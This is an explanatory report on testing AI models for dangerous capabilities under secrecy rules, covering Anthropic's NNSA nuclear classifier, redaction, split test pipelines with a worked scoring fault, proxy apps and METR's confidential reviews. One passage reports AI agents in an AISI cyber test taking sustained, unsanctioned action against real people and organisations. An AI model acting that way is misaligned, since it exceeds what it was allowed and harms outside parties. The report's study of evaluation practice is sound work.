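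Even a false-positive rate of 3% can produce mostly false alarms, because most people who talk to a chatbot about nuclear physics are not building a bomb. Suppose the classifier reads a million conversations on nuclear topics, of which 100 are harmful, and detects about 95 of the harmful ones. If it also flags 3.7% of the benign conversations, it raises about 37,000 false alarms, and only one flag in 390 is correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly one flag in 12 is correct. At a rate of zero, every flag is correct. The published result is consistent with all three rates. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test the classifier on about 3,000 benign prompts without a false positive.

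Even the 4% limit is probably too generous to the classifier, because the calculation assumes 80 independent examples that resemble real conversations. Anthropic generated its prompts from a smaller set of NNSA examples, and if some prompts were near-copies of each other, the test contained less information than 80 independent prompts would provide. The test would also be easier if Anthropic calculated the final score from prompts it had already used to refine the classifier. Anthropic describes the prompts as a means of validation, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the company used them both to train and to test.

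The detection figure has similar limits. It is based on about 220 harmful prompts, which gives a margin of error from about 91% to 97%. That range applies to prompts like the invented ones, which Anthropic describes as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges. Someone trying to hide a weapons project would presumably write less obvious prompts. Axios also misread the direction of the errors, first reporting the 5.2% as benign conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful, and later corrected the story.

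Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The sample was too small to support such a strong claim, and false alarms did appear when Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic found these mistakes with a second tool, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. False alarms are less of a problem if software can clear them, which is a good reason not to judge the classifier by its flags alone.

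Anthropic also reports that, during deployment, the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some of the company's red teamers, who sent them to Claude as part of their routine work and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a fairer test than the planned one in that nobody had prepared it, although red teamers' prompts may be more blatant than a real attacker's. Anthropic gives no rates for false alarms or detections in real traffic.

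Measuring those rates would be difficult because the arrangement with NNSA depends on synthetic prompts. Anthropic's staff could recognise a chat about the news without help. If the classifier flagged an odd question from someone who might be a physics student, the staff might want an NNSA expert's opinion, but the privacy rule that led to the synthetic prompts would be an obstacle. Missed conversations are a greater problem because the classifier doesn't flag them, so nobody knows to review them.

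### What NNSA reports back

Anthropic learned from the indicator list what a dangerous conversation looks like. NNSA passes on much less about whether Claude could give useful answers in such a conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 explains that the company runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relies on its partnership with NNSA. To protect sensitive information, NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic. Anthropic does not publish the results.

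Anthropic's safety policy at the time required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons. The chief executive and another senior officer decided whether a model had reached that level. For biological weapons, they could use detailed results from tests that Anthropic's staff had run or commissioned. They presumably received the nuclear evidence as a few figures and some advice, which they could act on but would have had trouble questioning. For instance, if NNSA's testers had failed to draw out the model's full ability, a high-level metric would not have shown it.

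The same document also describes a case in which even less information got through. Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.5 could raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. It decided that the model could not, but with less confidence than it wanted. It attributed much of this uncertainty to its limited understanding of the threat, which it attributed partly to "information access restrictions". This is the developer's own account, and it doesn't measure how much the restrictions contributed, but it is direct evidence that secrecy can weaken the threat model as well as the test.

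More recent documents contain less about nuclear testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, mentions that the outside testers included government organisations and that the areas tested included CBRN, but it has no section on nuclear risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has none either. Both cards have long sections on chemical and biological weapons.

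The partnership may have changed since then. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that March that the order had been given and that the Energy Department had begun reviewing all its contracts with the company. By October, Anthropic was making federal agreements again. Its *Partnerships* page lists a $150 million commitment to the Genesis Mission, a government science initiative, but that doesn't show whether NNSA still tests Claude.

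One advantage of turning a summary into software is that the classifier keeps working after the people who wrote the list of indicators have left. But models improve and users change how they write, and without NNSA, nobody at Anthropic could be sure that the indicators still marked the right boundary.

### Tear lines

Intelligence agencies face the same difficulty, and one of their answers is the tear line, a marked break in a classified report. The full account appears above the line, followed below it by a version of the substance that more people may read, such as local police or an allied government. The name comes from paper reports, whose lower part an officer could tear off and pass on. Intelligence Community Directive 209, issued by the US Director of National Intelligence in 2012, describes tear lines as portions of a report that give its substance without identifying sensitive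 sources, methods or operations.

Above the line, the fictional team's analyst could describe what an informant saw go wrong in a foreign laboratory, and when. Below it, she could write that past programmes lost more time to diagnosing failed experiments than to finding published methods, and that she has moderate confidence in this. The virologist could use the lower part to decide which proxy tasks to write, without learning that the informant exists.

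A tear line mostly removes information about how an agency knows something, which works well if the fact itself is harmless. It works badly for nuclear-weapons design, where the fact is Restricted Data no matter who supplied it. Biology is probably closer to ordinary intelligence, because much of the science is already public and the secret may be the informant's identity or the government's view of which step is hardest. If it is the government's view, the analyst's sentence below the line could reveal too much, and she would have to make it vaguer or drop it.

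When a writer removes the source, readers also can no longer judge how reliable the information is. The analyst's sentence might rest on one informant or on ten years of intercepted messages. A statement of confidence partly makes up for this, but only if editors keep it. In October 2002, the US government published an unclassified white paper on Iraq's weapons, based on a classified intelligence estimate. The classified text began its main finding with the words "We judge that". The public version left them out and so presented a judgment as fact, although keeping them would not have exposed any source. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that removing such caveats had misrepresented the agencies' views to the public. The case comes from outside AI, and its audience was the public, but a cleared analyst in a hurry could easily make the same cut.

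The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended that agencies begin a report with its most shareable version that still meant something, and let readers who needed more ask for it. Writing the summary first also helps an assessment team. An analyst who knows that the engineer will need the reason a task failed can record it in a shareable form during the test, instead of reconstructing it later from a classified log.

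### Verdicts, scores, lists and transcripts

The table compares four kinds of summary by what an uncleared recipient can do with them.

| Summary | Decide about a release | Improve the test | Build a safeguard | Check the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail verdict | Yes, on trust | No | No | No |
| Score | Yes, if the threshold is known | Slightly, by comparing runs | No | No |
| Indicator list | No | Slightly, as a guide to topics | Yes | No |
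| Redacted transcript | Partly | Yes, for many technical faults | Partly | Partly |

A manager who trusts the tester may need only a pass-or-fail verdict. The verdict reveals very little about the tasks, but it also hides how close the model came to the threshold. A company that receives "pass" for three models in a row can't tell whether the third was barely below the threshold.

A score solves that problem, but it can be misleading if the failures aren't explained. Suppose the analyst runs 50 classified tasks, and the team has agreed to call a model dangerous if it solves at least half. The model solves 20, or 40%, so she reports that it is below the threshold. But the harness crashed on 14 of the tasks. The model solved 56% of the 36 that ran properly, which is above the threshold. The crashed tasks might have been the longest and hardest, in which case 56% is too high. The engineer could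 investigate if he knew about the crashes, but he has no reason to if he sees only the score.

The analyst can give the engineer much of what he needs by sorting the failures into wrong answers, refusals, crashes and timeouts. These four counts reveal almost nothing about the tasks' content, but the engineer can tell from them whether to repair the harness, ask for a model with fewer safeguards, or accept that the model lacks the ability. He could also write the harness to produce the counts automatically. Cleared staff would then have to approve the format once, which takes far less work than reviewing every log.

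An indicator list describes worrying conversations, not what the model can do in them, so Anthropic could have built its filter around a model that knew nothing about nuclear weapons. A company needs the list to know what to block and the verdict to know how urgently to block it.

A transcript with the controlled parts blacked out is the most detailed of the four summaries. The engineer can see which tools the model called, where it got stuck and whether it gave up too early. But redacting transcripts takes a lot of cleared labour. With 50 tasks, ten attempts at each and 20 minutes to redact each transcript, one cleared reader would need more than four working weeks, which is nearly all of the 30 days for which the government can have early access to a model.

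Redaction can also reveal what it is meant to hide. If the analyst blacks out the model's correct statements and leaves the wrong ones because they seem harmless, the engineer can tell from the black bars which statements were correct. The analyst therefore has to remove everything on a sensitive topic, right or wrong, which makes the transcript safer but less useful. Even then, the surrounding text may help the engineer narrow down what was removed. Owners of commercial secrets face similar choices, and the independent evaluator METR negotiates with AI companies over what to redact from its reviews.

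Most teams would probably do best to start with a score with a stated level of confidence and a count of the types of failure. Redacted transcripts are worth the labour for the few tasks on which the verdict depends.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 and 2012, an attempt to publish two bird flu papers without their dangerous details ended with both appearing in full. The case differs from a sanitized summary of AI work because the research was open science and the redacted papers were meant for the public rather than for colleagues. But it is a rare public test of whether redacted work can stay useful.

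Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced forms of the H5N1 flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and asked the journals to comply.

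It also promised to give people with a legitimate need a way to see the missing details. The redaction depended on this promise, because many of those who could use the research to protect people needed the details. A laboratory that monitors bird flu in Vietnam can't look for dangerous mutations if nobody will tell it what they are. The editor of *Science*, Bruce Alberts, said that his journal's response would depend heavily on a written plan for giving the information to responsible scientists who asked for it.

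No system for sharing the full papers only with qualified readers was ready in time. In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought together 22 participants in Geneva, including flu researchers and journal representatives. They had to consider who would hold the full papers, who would qualify to read them and on what conditions. The group recognised that setting up a mechanism quickly would be very difficult because of the national and international issues involved. It concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers and that publishing them in full after a delay would do more for public health.

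Export rules added another difficulty. Details that the authors withheld from publication might no longer have counted as fundamental research, so sending them to a foreign laboratory might have required a licence. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

In March 2012 the American advisory board examined revised versions of both papers and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. It changed its advice partly because there was no workable access system, and partly because the revised papers made the risks and benefits clearer. Fouchier now explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

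The episode doesn't prove that redaction would have failed, because the board's view of the danger changed at the same time. It was also an unusually hard case for redaction. The people who needed the details worked in many countries, and nobody had a list of them. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and other scientists had seen the manuscripts. A hostile reader could have learned even from the redacted versions that the experiment could succeed, which may be among the most useful things to know.

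A team on one project has an easier task because it knows who its uncleared members are, has contracts with them and can decide what each will receive before anyone runs a test. But it can still repeat the 2011 mistake of removing details before working out how the people who need them will get them. If the virologist finds the analyst's summary too thin to write good tasks from, she needs someone to ask who has the authority to show her more.

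## Can people build good tests for material they may not see?

Uncleared engineers can build most of a good test for controlled material, because most of the code works the same way whatever the tasks contain. The risk is in the small part that depends on the tasks' content. A fault there may appear only when cleared staff run the real tasks, and they may not recognise it as a fault.

Suppose the fictional team uses a split pipeline for a test with 200 controlled tasks. Only the analyst will ever see those tasks, and the other two will get nothing back but short error reports.

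### Building the test, step by step

The three start by agreeing on a file format for tasks, which covers the question, the tools the model may use, the reference answer and the rule for marking. *Inspect*, UK AISI's open-source test framework, has separate components for the dataset, the solver (the steps that take a model through a task) and the scorer. With a format like this, the analyst can replace the virologist's dataset with her own without changing the engineer's solver or scorer.

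The engineer also has to guess what the tasks will require when designing the format. If the format allows one short answer per question and some of the analyst's questions have four acceptable answers, the analyst has to drop three of those answers or ask for a change. Any such request discloses something about the tasks. Asking for a list of answers reveals almost nothing, but asking for a field that holds a series of pressure readings would reveal more. The analyst can avoid this by asking at the outset for several general-purpose fields, including some she doesn't need.

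Next, the engineer debugs the harness on the proxy tasks until it runs without crashing and its scores match the virologist's. This tests only the code that the proxies use. He also sets limits to suit the proxies, such as how long a model may work on each task. If the controlled tasks are longer, those limits will cut good attempts short. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

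The harness then has to move to the closed network, where a lot of ordinary software fails without the internet. The harness may download code libraries or test files as it runs, or send answers to a second language model for marking. The model under test may also need a connection. When CAISI reviewed its own evaluations in late 2025, it found that models used the internet mostly to install software. A model that can't install a tool it needs may fail a task it could otherwise have solved. And if the analyst can't get the marking model the engineer used, she has to use another, which may mark differently.

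The engineer can prepare for much of this. The instructions for *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, explain how to store the test files in advance for a machine with no network access, and recommend keeping about 100 gigabytes free. He can also rehearse by disconnecting his own test environment from the network. AISI designed its sandboxing tools, which confine a model during a test, to control network access separately from the tools the model can use.

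After the transfer, the open and closed copies of the software begin to differ. AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) came out on 20 May, two years after Inspect's public launch. If the version numbers have run in sequence since then, that is about two releases a week. If the agency takes six weeks to approve new software, the closed copy is about a dozen releases behind on the day it arrives. The analyst may then report a bug that the engineer fixed a month ago, or send her a fix that doesn't work with her version. The team can freeze one version for the whole assessment and keep an identical copy on the open side, but the frozen version won't get other people's bug fixes and may not support models released later.

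Settings can differ too, even when the software is the same. By reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted online, CAISI discovered that they were running SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, without internet access, while CAISI was running it with access. Nobody posts transcripts of classified tasks, so a similar mismatch in classified testing could last for years.

Cleared staff then load the controlled tasks. They know the subject but may never have written a task file, so they might put an explanation in the answer field or give an answer in the wrong units. The engineer can supply a small program that checks every file for empty fields, duplicates and text where a number should be, though the program can't check whether an answer is right.

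The last step is sending error reports back. The full log has to stay inside, and even a one-line error message can reveal controlled material. For example, when Python fails to convert text into a number, its standard error message quotes the text, which could be part of the answer on a controlled task. The engineer therefore has to write the harness to replace such messages with a code, a count or a line number.

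### How 60% becomes 51%

Suppose the model can actually solve 120 of the 200 controlled tasks (60%), and the team has agreed to raise the alarm if it solves at least 110 (55%). But the scorer stops reading a number at the first comma, so it reads "1,500" as 1. Debugging didn't reveal this fault because all the proxy answers were below 1,000. On the controlled tasks, the scorer marks 18 of the model's 120 correct answers (15%) wrong. The measured score is therefore 102 out of 200, or 51%, and the analyst reports that the model is below the alarm line.

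The engineer has no reason to doubt the 51% score, because it is plausible and his harness passed every test he gave it. Sorting the failures by type doesn't reveal the 18 lost answers, because the harness counts them as wrong.

The analyst has evidence of the fault but may not recognise it. Her results file lists 98 failures, of which 80 are real. In one of the other 18, the reference answer is 1500 and the file records the model's answer as 1. To her, that looks like a bad mistake by a model that gets about half the tasks wrong. The engineer would wonder why the model kept giving such tiny answers, and would suspect his own code. The analyst could find the fault if she opened the full transcripts, but nothing in her results gives her a reason to. If she read ten transcripts chosen at random from the 98 failures, she would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one false failure.

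Eleven lost answers would have brought the score below the line. A careful team would notice that a score of 51% on 200 tasks has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the true figure could be above 55%. Writing more tasks is the natural response, but it doesn't fix the scoring error. With 2,000 tasks, the margin shrinks to about two points, but the scorer still voids 15% of the correct answers, so the team becomes confident in a wrong result.

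Faults can also make a score too high. CAISI had not told models taking CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, that they must use the flaw described in the task, so a model could succeed another way, such as by overloading the target. CAISI has since changed the instructions so that using another method counts as a failure. This kind of fault is probably easier to catch in a dangerous-capability assessment, because people go back and check an alarming score.

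### Planted answers, error codes and a cleared engineer

The easiest check is for the analyst to plant answers she knows are right. She picks 20 controlled tasks at random, writes out the correct answers and runs them through the scorer, which should accept them all. If the fault affects 15% of the tasks, this has about a 97% chance of exposing it. If the fault affects only 5%, the chance falls to about 66%, so she should plant more. She also has to write the answers the way a model would. If she copies "1500" from her reference file instead of writing "1,500", the scorer accepts it and the fault stays hidden. Planting a few wrong answers would show whether the scorer also accepts answers it should reject.

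The engineer could add an error code that counts how often the scorer ignores part of an answer. The count would be zero on the proxies and at least 18 on the controlled tasks. He would then know which lines of code to examine, though not what the scorer had ignored. However, he has to think of adding the error code before he knows about the fault. Once he has worked out the cause, he will also know that the model wrote at least 18 answers with a comma in them. That is probably harmless, but the analyst has to approve the error code first.

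Another option is to have a language model read the transcripts. CAISI does this because reading them all by hand takes too long. It started with reviewing models that flagged too much, corrected them by hand, and combined the verdicts of several models. The reviewing models became more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. For example, a reviewing model given the reference answer 1500 would probably flag a transcript in which the tested model wrote "1,500" and got no credit. For controlled tasks, though, the reviewing models also need approval and have to run on the closed network.

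A cleared engineer can find faults that nobody anticipated, because they can read both the results and the code. The UK AI Security Institute has taken this approach for its chemical and biological platform, reserving a software post for UK nationals who obtain Security Check (SC) clearance.

Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, did something similar in 1944 when it ordered punch-card calculating machines from IBM. Archer (2021) reports in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* that IBM couldn't send anyone to assemble the machines because their destination was secret. IBM instead named its best maintenance man, John Johnston, who had already been drafted, and the Army assigned him to Los Alamos. The machines arrived three days before he did, and the physicists assembled them themselves. The following month, Johnston suggested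 speeding up the calculations with a prototype he had seen at IBM, and the laboratory ordered special machines. IBM's other engineers knew nothing about the calculations, and the physicists apparently hadn't heard of the prototype. This is a single case from outside AI, but it shows what a tool specialist can contribute after seeing the secret problem.

### What AI testers have published

Very little public evidence exists on how well split pipelines work for AI. Inspect, the framework AISI released in May 2024, is an obvious candidate for the open half of such a pipeline. By June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to its code. The evaluation group Apollo Research gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect.

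AISI also reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools. It doesn't name them or mention a classified network, and there appears to be no public account of anyone running Inspect on one. The instructions for machines with no network access aren't evidence that anyone has, since many ordinary research computers are also offline. An open framework still has advantages for classified work, because cleared staff can examine all of its code before they install it. Hundreds of outside users have also found some of the bugs already, though they can't find bugs in a scorer that the engineer wrote for one secret assessment.

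Testers also have reason to isolate their work to keep models from acting outside the test. AISI disclosed in 2026 that during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it described changes to the security of its evaluations. If more testers disconnect their systems for this reason, engineers will get more practice building software that works offline, even for tasks that aren't secret.

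DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISI, is an example of what people can build in the open. Its questions are realistic but ambiguous in purpose, whereas earlier tests concentrated on explicitly harmful requests. The topics include molecular design and synthesis procedures. According to FedScoop, the models' ratings of each question's sensitivity differed significantly from the experts', and the models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

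These results measure how models handle ambiguous chemistry questions. They don't establish how the same models would do on controlled tasks, and neither Scale nor CAISI appears to have published a comparison. Cleared staff could make one without releasing any content by running the same 30 or so models on a set of controlled chemistry tasks and publishing only the correlation between the two sets of scores.

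Even a high correlation might only reflect general ability. Newer models do better at nearly everything, so DualChem scores would probably also correlate with scores on a history exam. A better check is whether models that do unusually well on DualChem for their general ability also do unusually well on the controlled tasks. A proxy can also rank models correctly but give higher or lower scores than the controlled tasks do. If an alarm line of 55% on the controlled tasks corresponds to 75% on the proxies, a team that applies 55% to both will raise a lot of false alarms. If it corresponds to 40%, the team will miss dangerous models.

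Proxies are likely to be better when someone who knows the controlled material helps write them, as NNSA did when it supplied example prompts for Anthropic's filter. In the fictional team, the analyst could read the virologist's proxies and mark the ones least like the real tasks, but her marks would also need review.

### Stand-ins for weapons codes

US weapons laboratories have worked with proxies of a different kind for years. A proxy application is a small program that imitates one or more features of a much larger one, its parent. David Richards of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory led work on them for the Exascale Computing Project, an Energy Department supercomputing programme. In *What is a proxy app and why should I care?*, Richards (2017) explained that laboratories make them when they can't share the parent, perhaps because it is classified or export-controlled, or when researchers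 want something smaller to experiment with. Quicksilver, for instance, is a proxy for Livermore's Mercury, which calculates how particles move through matter, and *SNAP* is a proxy for PARTISN, a Los Alamos code.

Laboratories use these programs to choose supercomputers and to discuss future hardware with companies like Nvidia and AMD. A chip designer can therefore work on a laboratory's problems without access to its restricted code, much as the engineer can build a harness without access to the controlled tasks.

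Richards, Aaziz and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Performance Assessment of Proxy Apps and Parents*, measured how closely proxies match their parent programs. They recorded how each program used the hardware, including memory use and the mix of instructions. They then compared the programs in pairs using the cosine similarity of these measurements, which is high when two programs use the hardware in the same proportions. On ordinary processors, most proxies were similar to their parents, with two clear exceptions. McKinsey, Brink and Pearce (2026), in *On Similarity of Computational Kernels in our Codes and Proxies*, put the result at six matches out of eight.

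Both pairs had matched on ordinary processors, but neither matched on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Richards and colleagues called the GPU findings "very initial results", and their measuring software was still unstable. But McKinsey and colleagues found a smaller difference of the same kind with better-controlled code. They took one calculation that appears in two programs and checked by hand that the two versions were equivalent. The versions' running times were within 1% of each other on an ordinary processor, but one was consistently 15% faster on a GPU.

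A proxy that matches in one setting may not match in another. In AI testing, a set of proxy tasks might predict a chatbot's controlled score well but fail once the same model can use tools, or work for this year's models but not next year's. A team would have to repeat the comparison with controlled tasks every so often, and only its cleared members could do it.

The published matches also provide little evidence about proxies with secret parents. The two exceptions and the two GPU pairs all had open-source parents, such as the molecular simulator LAMMPS, so researchers could measure both proxy and parent. The ECP Proxy App Project (2020) compares several proxies with their parents in a table, but includes SNAP without its parent, PARTISN. McKinsey and colleagues write that it is often unknown how well benchmarks represent the laboratories' real codes.

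People can also misuse a good proxy. Quicksilver comes with a default problem for quickly checking that the program runs. That problem has more high-energy particles than the intended benchmark, which changes how the program uses memory, so measuring performance on it gives misleading results. A proxy can also mislead when the problem it runs is too small. McKinsey and colleagues ran 46 small test programs and found that only one gave measurements that stayed stable as the problem grew from 2.1 megabytes of data, while 42 did from 33.6 megabytes. A five-minute proxy task may be just as poor a guide to how a model behaves on a task that takes it five hours.

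Richards warned against improving the proxy instead of the real application. An engineer who spends three weeks finding the prompts that raise a model's score on the virologist's tasks could make the same mistake, since those prompts may not raise its score on the controlled ones. Richards also said that proxies are most useful when experts in the subject help create them. In his experience, outside research with proxies went well when the researchers stayed in touch with the people who had written them.

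### What the punch-card operators knew

*Los Alamos From Below*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, describes how technical staff worked faster after learning the purpose of their secret work. The Army had sent young men with engineering ability to Los Alamos to run the IBM machines without telling them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, then got permission from the security staff for Feynman to explain the project to them. Feynman recalls that they began to work at night without supervision and to invent better methods, and that they finished nine problems in the next three months, which is nine times their earlier rate.

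Archer's history supports the claim that output rose overall. The group went from less than one problem a month to three a month, completing 12 from April to July 1945. But other things had also changed. A major part of the gain came from running up to three problems at once on cards of different colours, which alone could have roughly tripled the output. The special machines that followed Johnston's suggestion had gone into use in November 1944, and in January 1945 Feynman had replaced a supervisor who, by Feynman's account, neglected managing people because he was playing with the machines.

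The group finished no problems in March 1945, so the new machines and the new supervisor weren't enough on their own. Feynman's talk may explain the later rise in output, but the timing is weak evidence for this, because Archer can only say that Feynman probably gave the talk in April, and seems to infer that date partly from the rise itself. The operators might also have found the coloured-card method because they now understood the work, in which case the talk deserves some of the credit for the method's benefit. We can't separate these causes using a single anecdote.

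When the operators found a wrong number on a card, they used to go back and repeat the work. They later noticed that an error spread only to nearby cards in each cycle, so they could recalculate about ten cards instead of the whole deck of 50. They had to understand the calculation to notice this, but they didn't need to know anything about bombs.

Feynman also describes a case where written instructions weren't enough. Los Alamos sent the uranium plant at Oak Ridge instructions for measuring its product, but the staff never got the measurements right, so the physicist Emilio Segrè went to see the plant. He found them handling uranium solution in a way that would become dangerous once the uranium was purified. The Army had calculated a safe amount without knowing that water made much smaller amounts dangerous. When Feynman went to explain the safety rules, an officer wanted him to leave out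 the reasons. Feynman insisted that people couldn't follow such rules without understanding them, and a colonel let him explain. The plant's engineers then began making their own safety calculations.

Feynman is the hero of this story and told it decades later, so it deserves some caution. But an analyst can often tell an engineer something useful about the structure of the tasks without explaining their content. If she had told him at the start that the answers ranged from below 1 to above 10,000, he would probably have tried some large numbers and found the problem with the comma before handing over the harness.

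## What does a secure reading room allow?

The analyst would have less to describe if the virologist could read the classified study herself in a secure reading room. She would see the full text, including the sources and doubts that a sanitized summary might leave out. How much she could then contribute would depend on what the rules let her do in the room and say outside it.

### Reading, querying and rerunning

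Some well-documented examples come from outside AI. In 2016 Germany's economics ministry opened a room where members of parliament could read draft texts of TTIP, a trade treaty the European Union and the United States were negotiating. Members handed in their phones and had two hours to read on a screen, under supervision. They could take handwritten notes but couldn't copy out passages or bring an adviser. A member with no training in trade law could easily spend most of the visit on a clause that didn't matter.

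The US Census Bureau allows much more in its research data centres, where outside researchers work with confidential records on firms and households. The Bureau first has to approve the project. The researcher then passes a background check and swears a lifelong oath of confidentiality, and breaking it can mean five years in prison. She can write and run her own analyses at a terminal, but she can't copy the data out. Before she takes a table of results home, officials check whether anyone could identify a particular firm or person from it.

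In the earlier example, a faulty scorer lowered a model's score from 60% to 51%. A visitor who could read only the final report would have no reason to doubt the 51%. If she could also read the transcripts, she might notice correct answers marked wrong. If she were also allowed to rerun the test, she could repair the scorer and get the right score.

In the United States, notes that reveal classified information are classified too, so the virologist would have to mark hers and leave them in a safe for her next visit. If she wanted to take away a list of topics for new proxy tasks, an official would have to check it first, and would need to know the study well enough to notice if the list as a whole revealed its main conclusion. Nobody could check what she remembered, though. She would go home knowing which step stopped a foreign programme, and would have to avoid revealing it whenever she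 wrote a test question.

### Who can come in

A secure reading room gives cleared people a place to read classified material when they have none of their own. The virologist needs a clearance before the agency can show her the study, and the room doesn't speed up the vetting. But once she is cleared, she still can't read the study in her university office, which has no approved safe or closed computer, and the agency won't install them for two days of reading. A cleared employee of a small AI company would have the same problem and could use the same room.

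A secure reading room also helps when the only barrier to access is a restriction set by the document's owner. A company may trust an outside expert but not the security of her laptop, or it may worry about where a copy of its report would end up. In either case, it can let her read the report on its premises under a contract.

Someone whom the law excludes, such as the engineer, still can't read the material in the room, because physical security doesn't change the rules on clearance or deemed exports. He can benefit only indirectly, if the virologist learns something there that she is allowed to tell him.

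### What happened when data centres opened nearby

The economists Abhishek Nagaraj and Matteo Tranchero studied the Census centres in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (2023). The first centre opened in Boston in 1994, and others opened in different cities in different years, so the economists could compare changes in researchers' work after a centre opened nearby with changes among researchers who didn't yet have one. The confidential data already existed, but researchers without a nearby centre had to travel to another city to use it.

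After a centre opened, use of the data spread. Local economists who did empirical work published more articles in leading journals, and policy documents cited them more often. Some of the gain came from colleagues who never used the confidential data.

This suggests that a room's location matters, and an agency with one room in Washington may get little help from experts in California. But the study measured publications and citations, not the accuracy of conclusions. Census researchers can also run their own analyses, so a room where people may only read would probably help less. Universities apply to host a centre, and those that succeed may have been improving anyway, though this is easier to allow for because the centres opened at different times.

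Officials checked every table that left the centres, but useful ideas apparently still spread to colleagues who had never been inside. That is good for economics but a concern for weapons work, because the ideas that spread from a dangerous-capability assessment could include some that the room is meant to protect.

### METR's access to company secrets

The closest documented practice in AI is that of METR, whose staff read AI companies' confidential material and publish their own assessments. Because these are company secrets rather than state secrets, the terms of METR's access are a better guide to the restrictions companies set than to the rules for classified work.

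In 2025 Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report with METR, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reader who has both versions can judge whether each cut was justified. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, it again had the unredacted text, and it also reviewed the redactions for the public version.

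Checking redactions doesn't catch evidence that a company leaves out of its report entirely, however. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns a February 2026 report in which Anthropic had not asked for comment on any specific redactions. The report still relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A contract that lets a reviewer comment only on redactions misses these omissions, which are also harder for readers to notice because no redaction marks them.

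METR published two versions of that review. The first, which METR recommends, covers the report as METR received it, and the second covers the changes Anthropic was expected to make. Publishing both lets outsiders see what a confidential reader objected to before the company had a chance to fix it.

Access has sometimes gone well beyond reading. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text they write while working out an answer). METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

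Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert in testing frontier models and to hold no equity in the company. The team's six members work on company hardware in a company workspace, with nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

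Company hardware also keeps the secrets off METR's own systems, which attackers have targeted. METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole a key to its account for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, put the terms to a harder test. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

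Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

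So Anthropic couldn't stop METR from publishing a conclusion, but it could redact most of the reasons for it. This matters more because, by METR's account, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reader might have reached a different conclusion, and the public can't get a second reading. Outsiders would have lost little by taking a trusted reader's word if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion.

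Cotra (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A financial auditor can keep a company's accounts confidential because other people know the rules the auditor applied, whereas an evaluator of frontier models often has to invent the rules.

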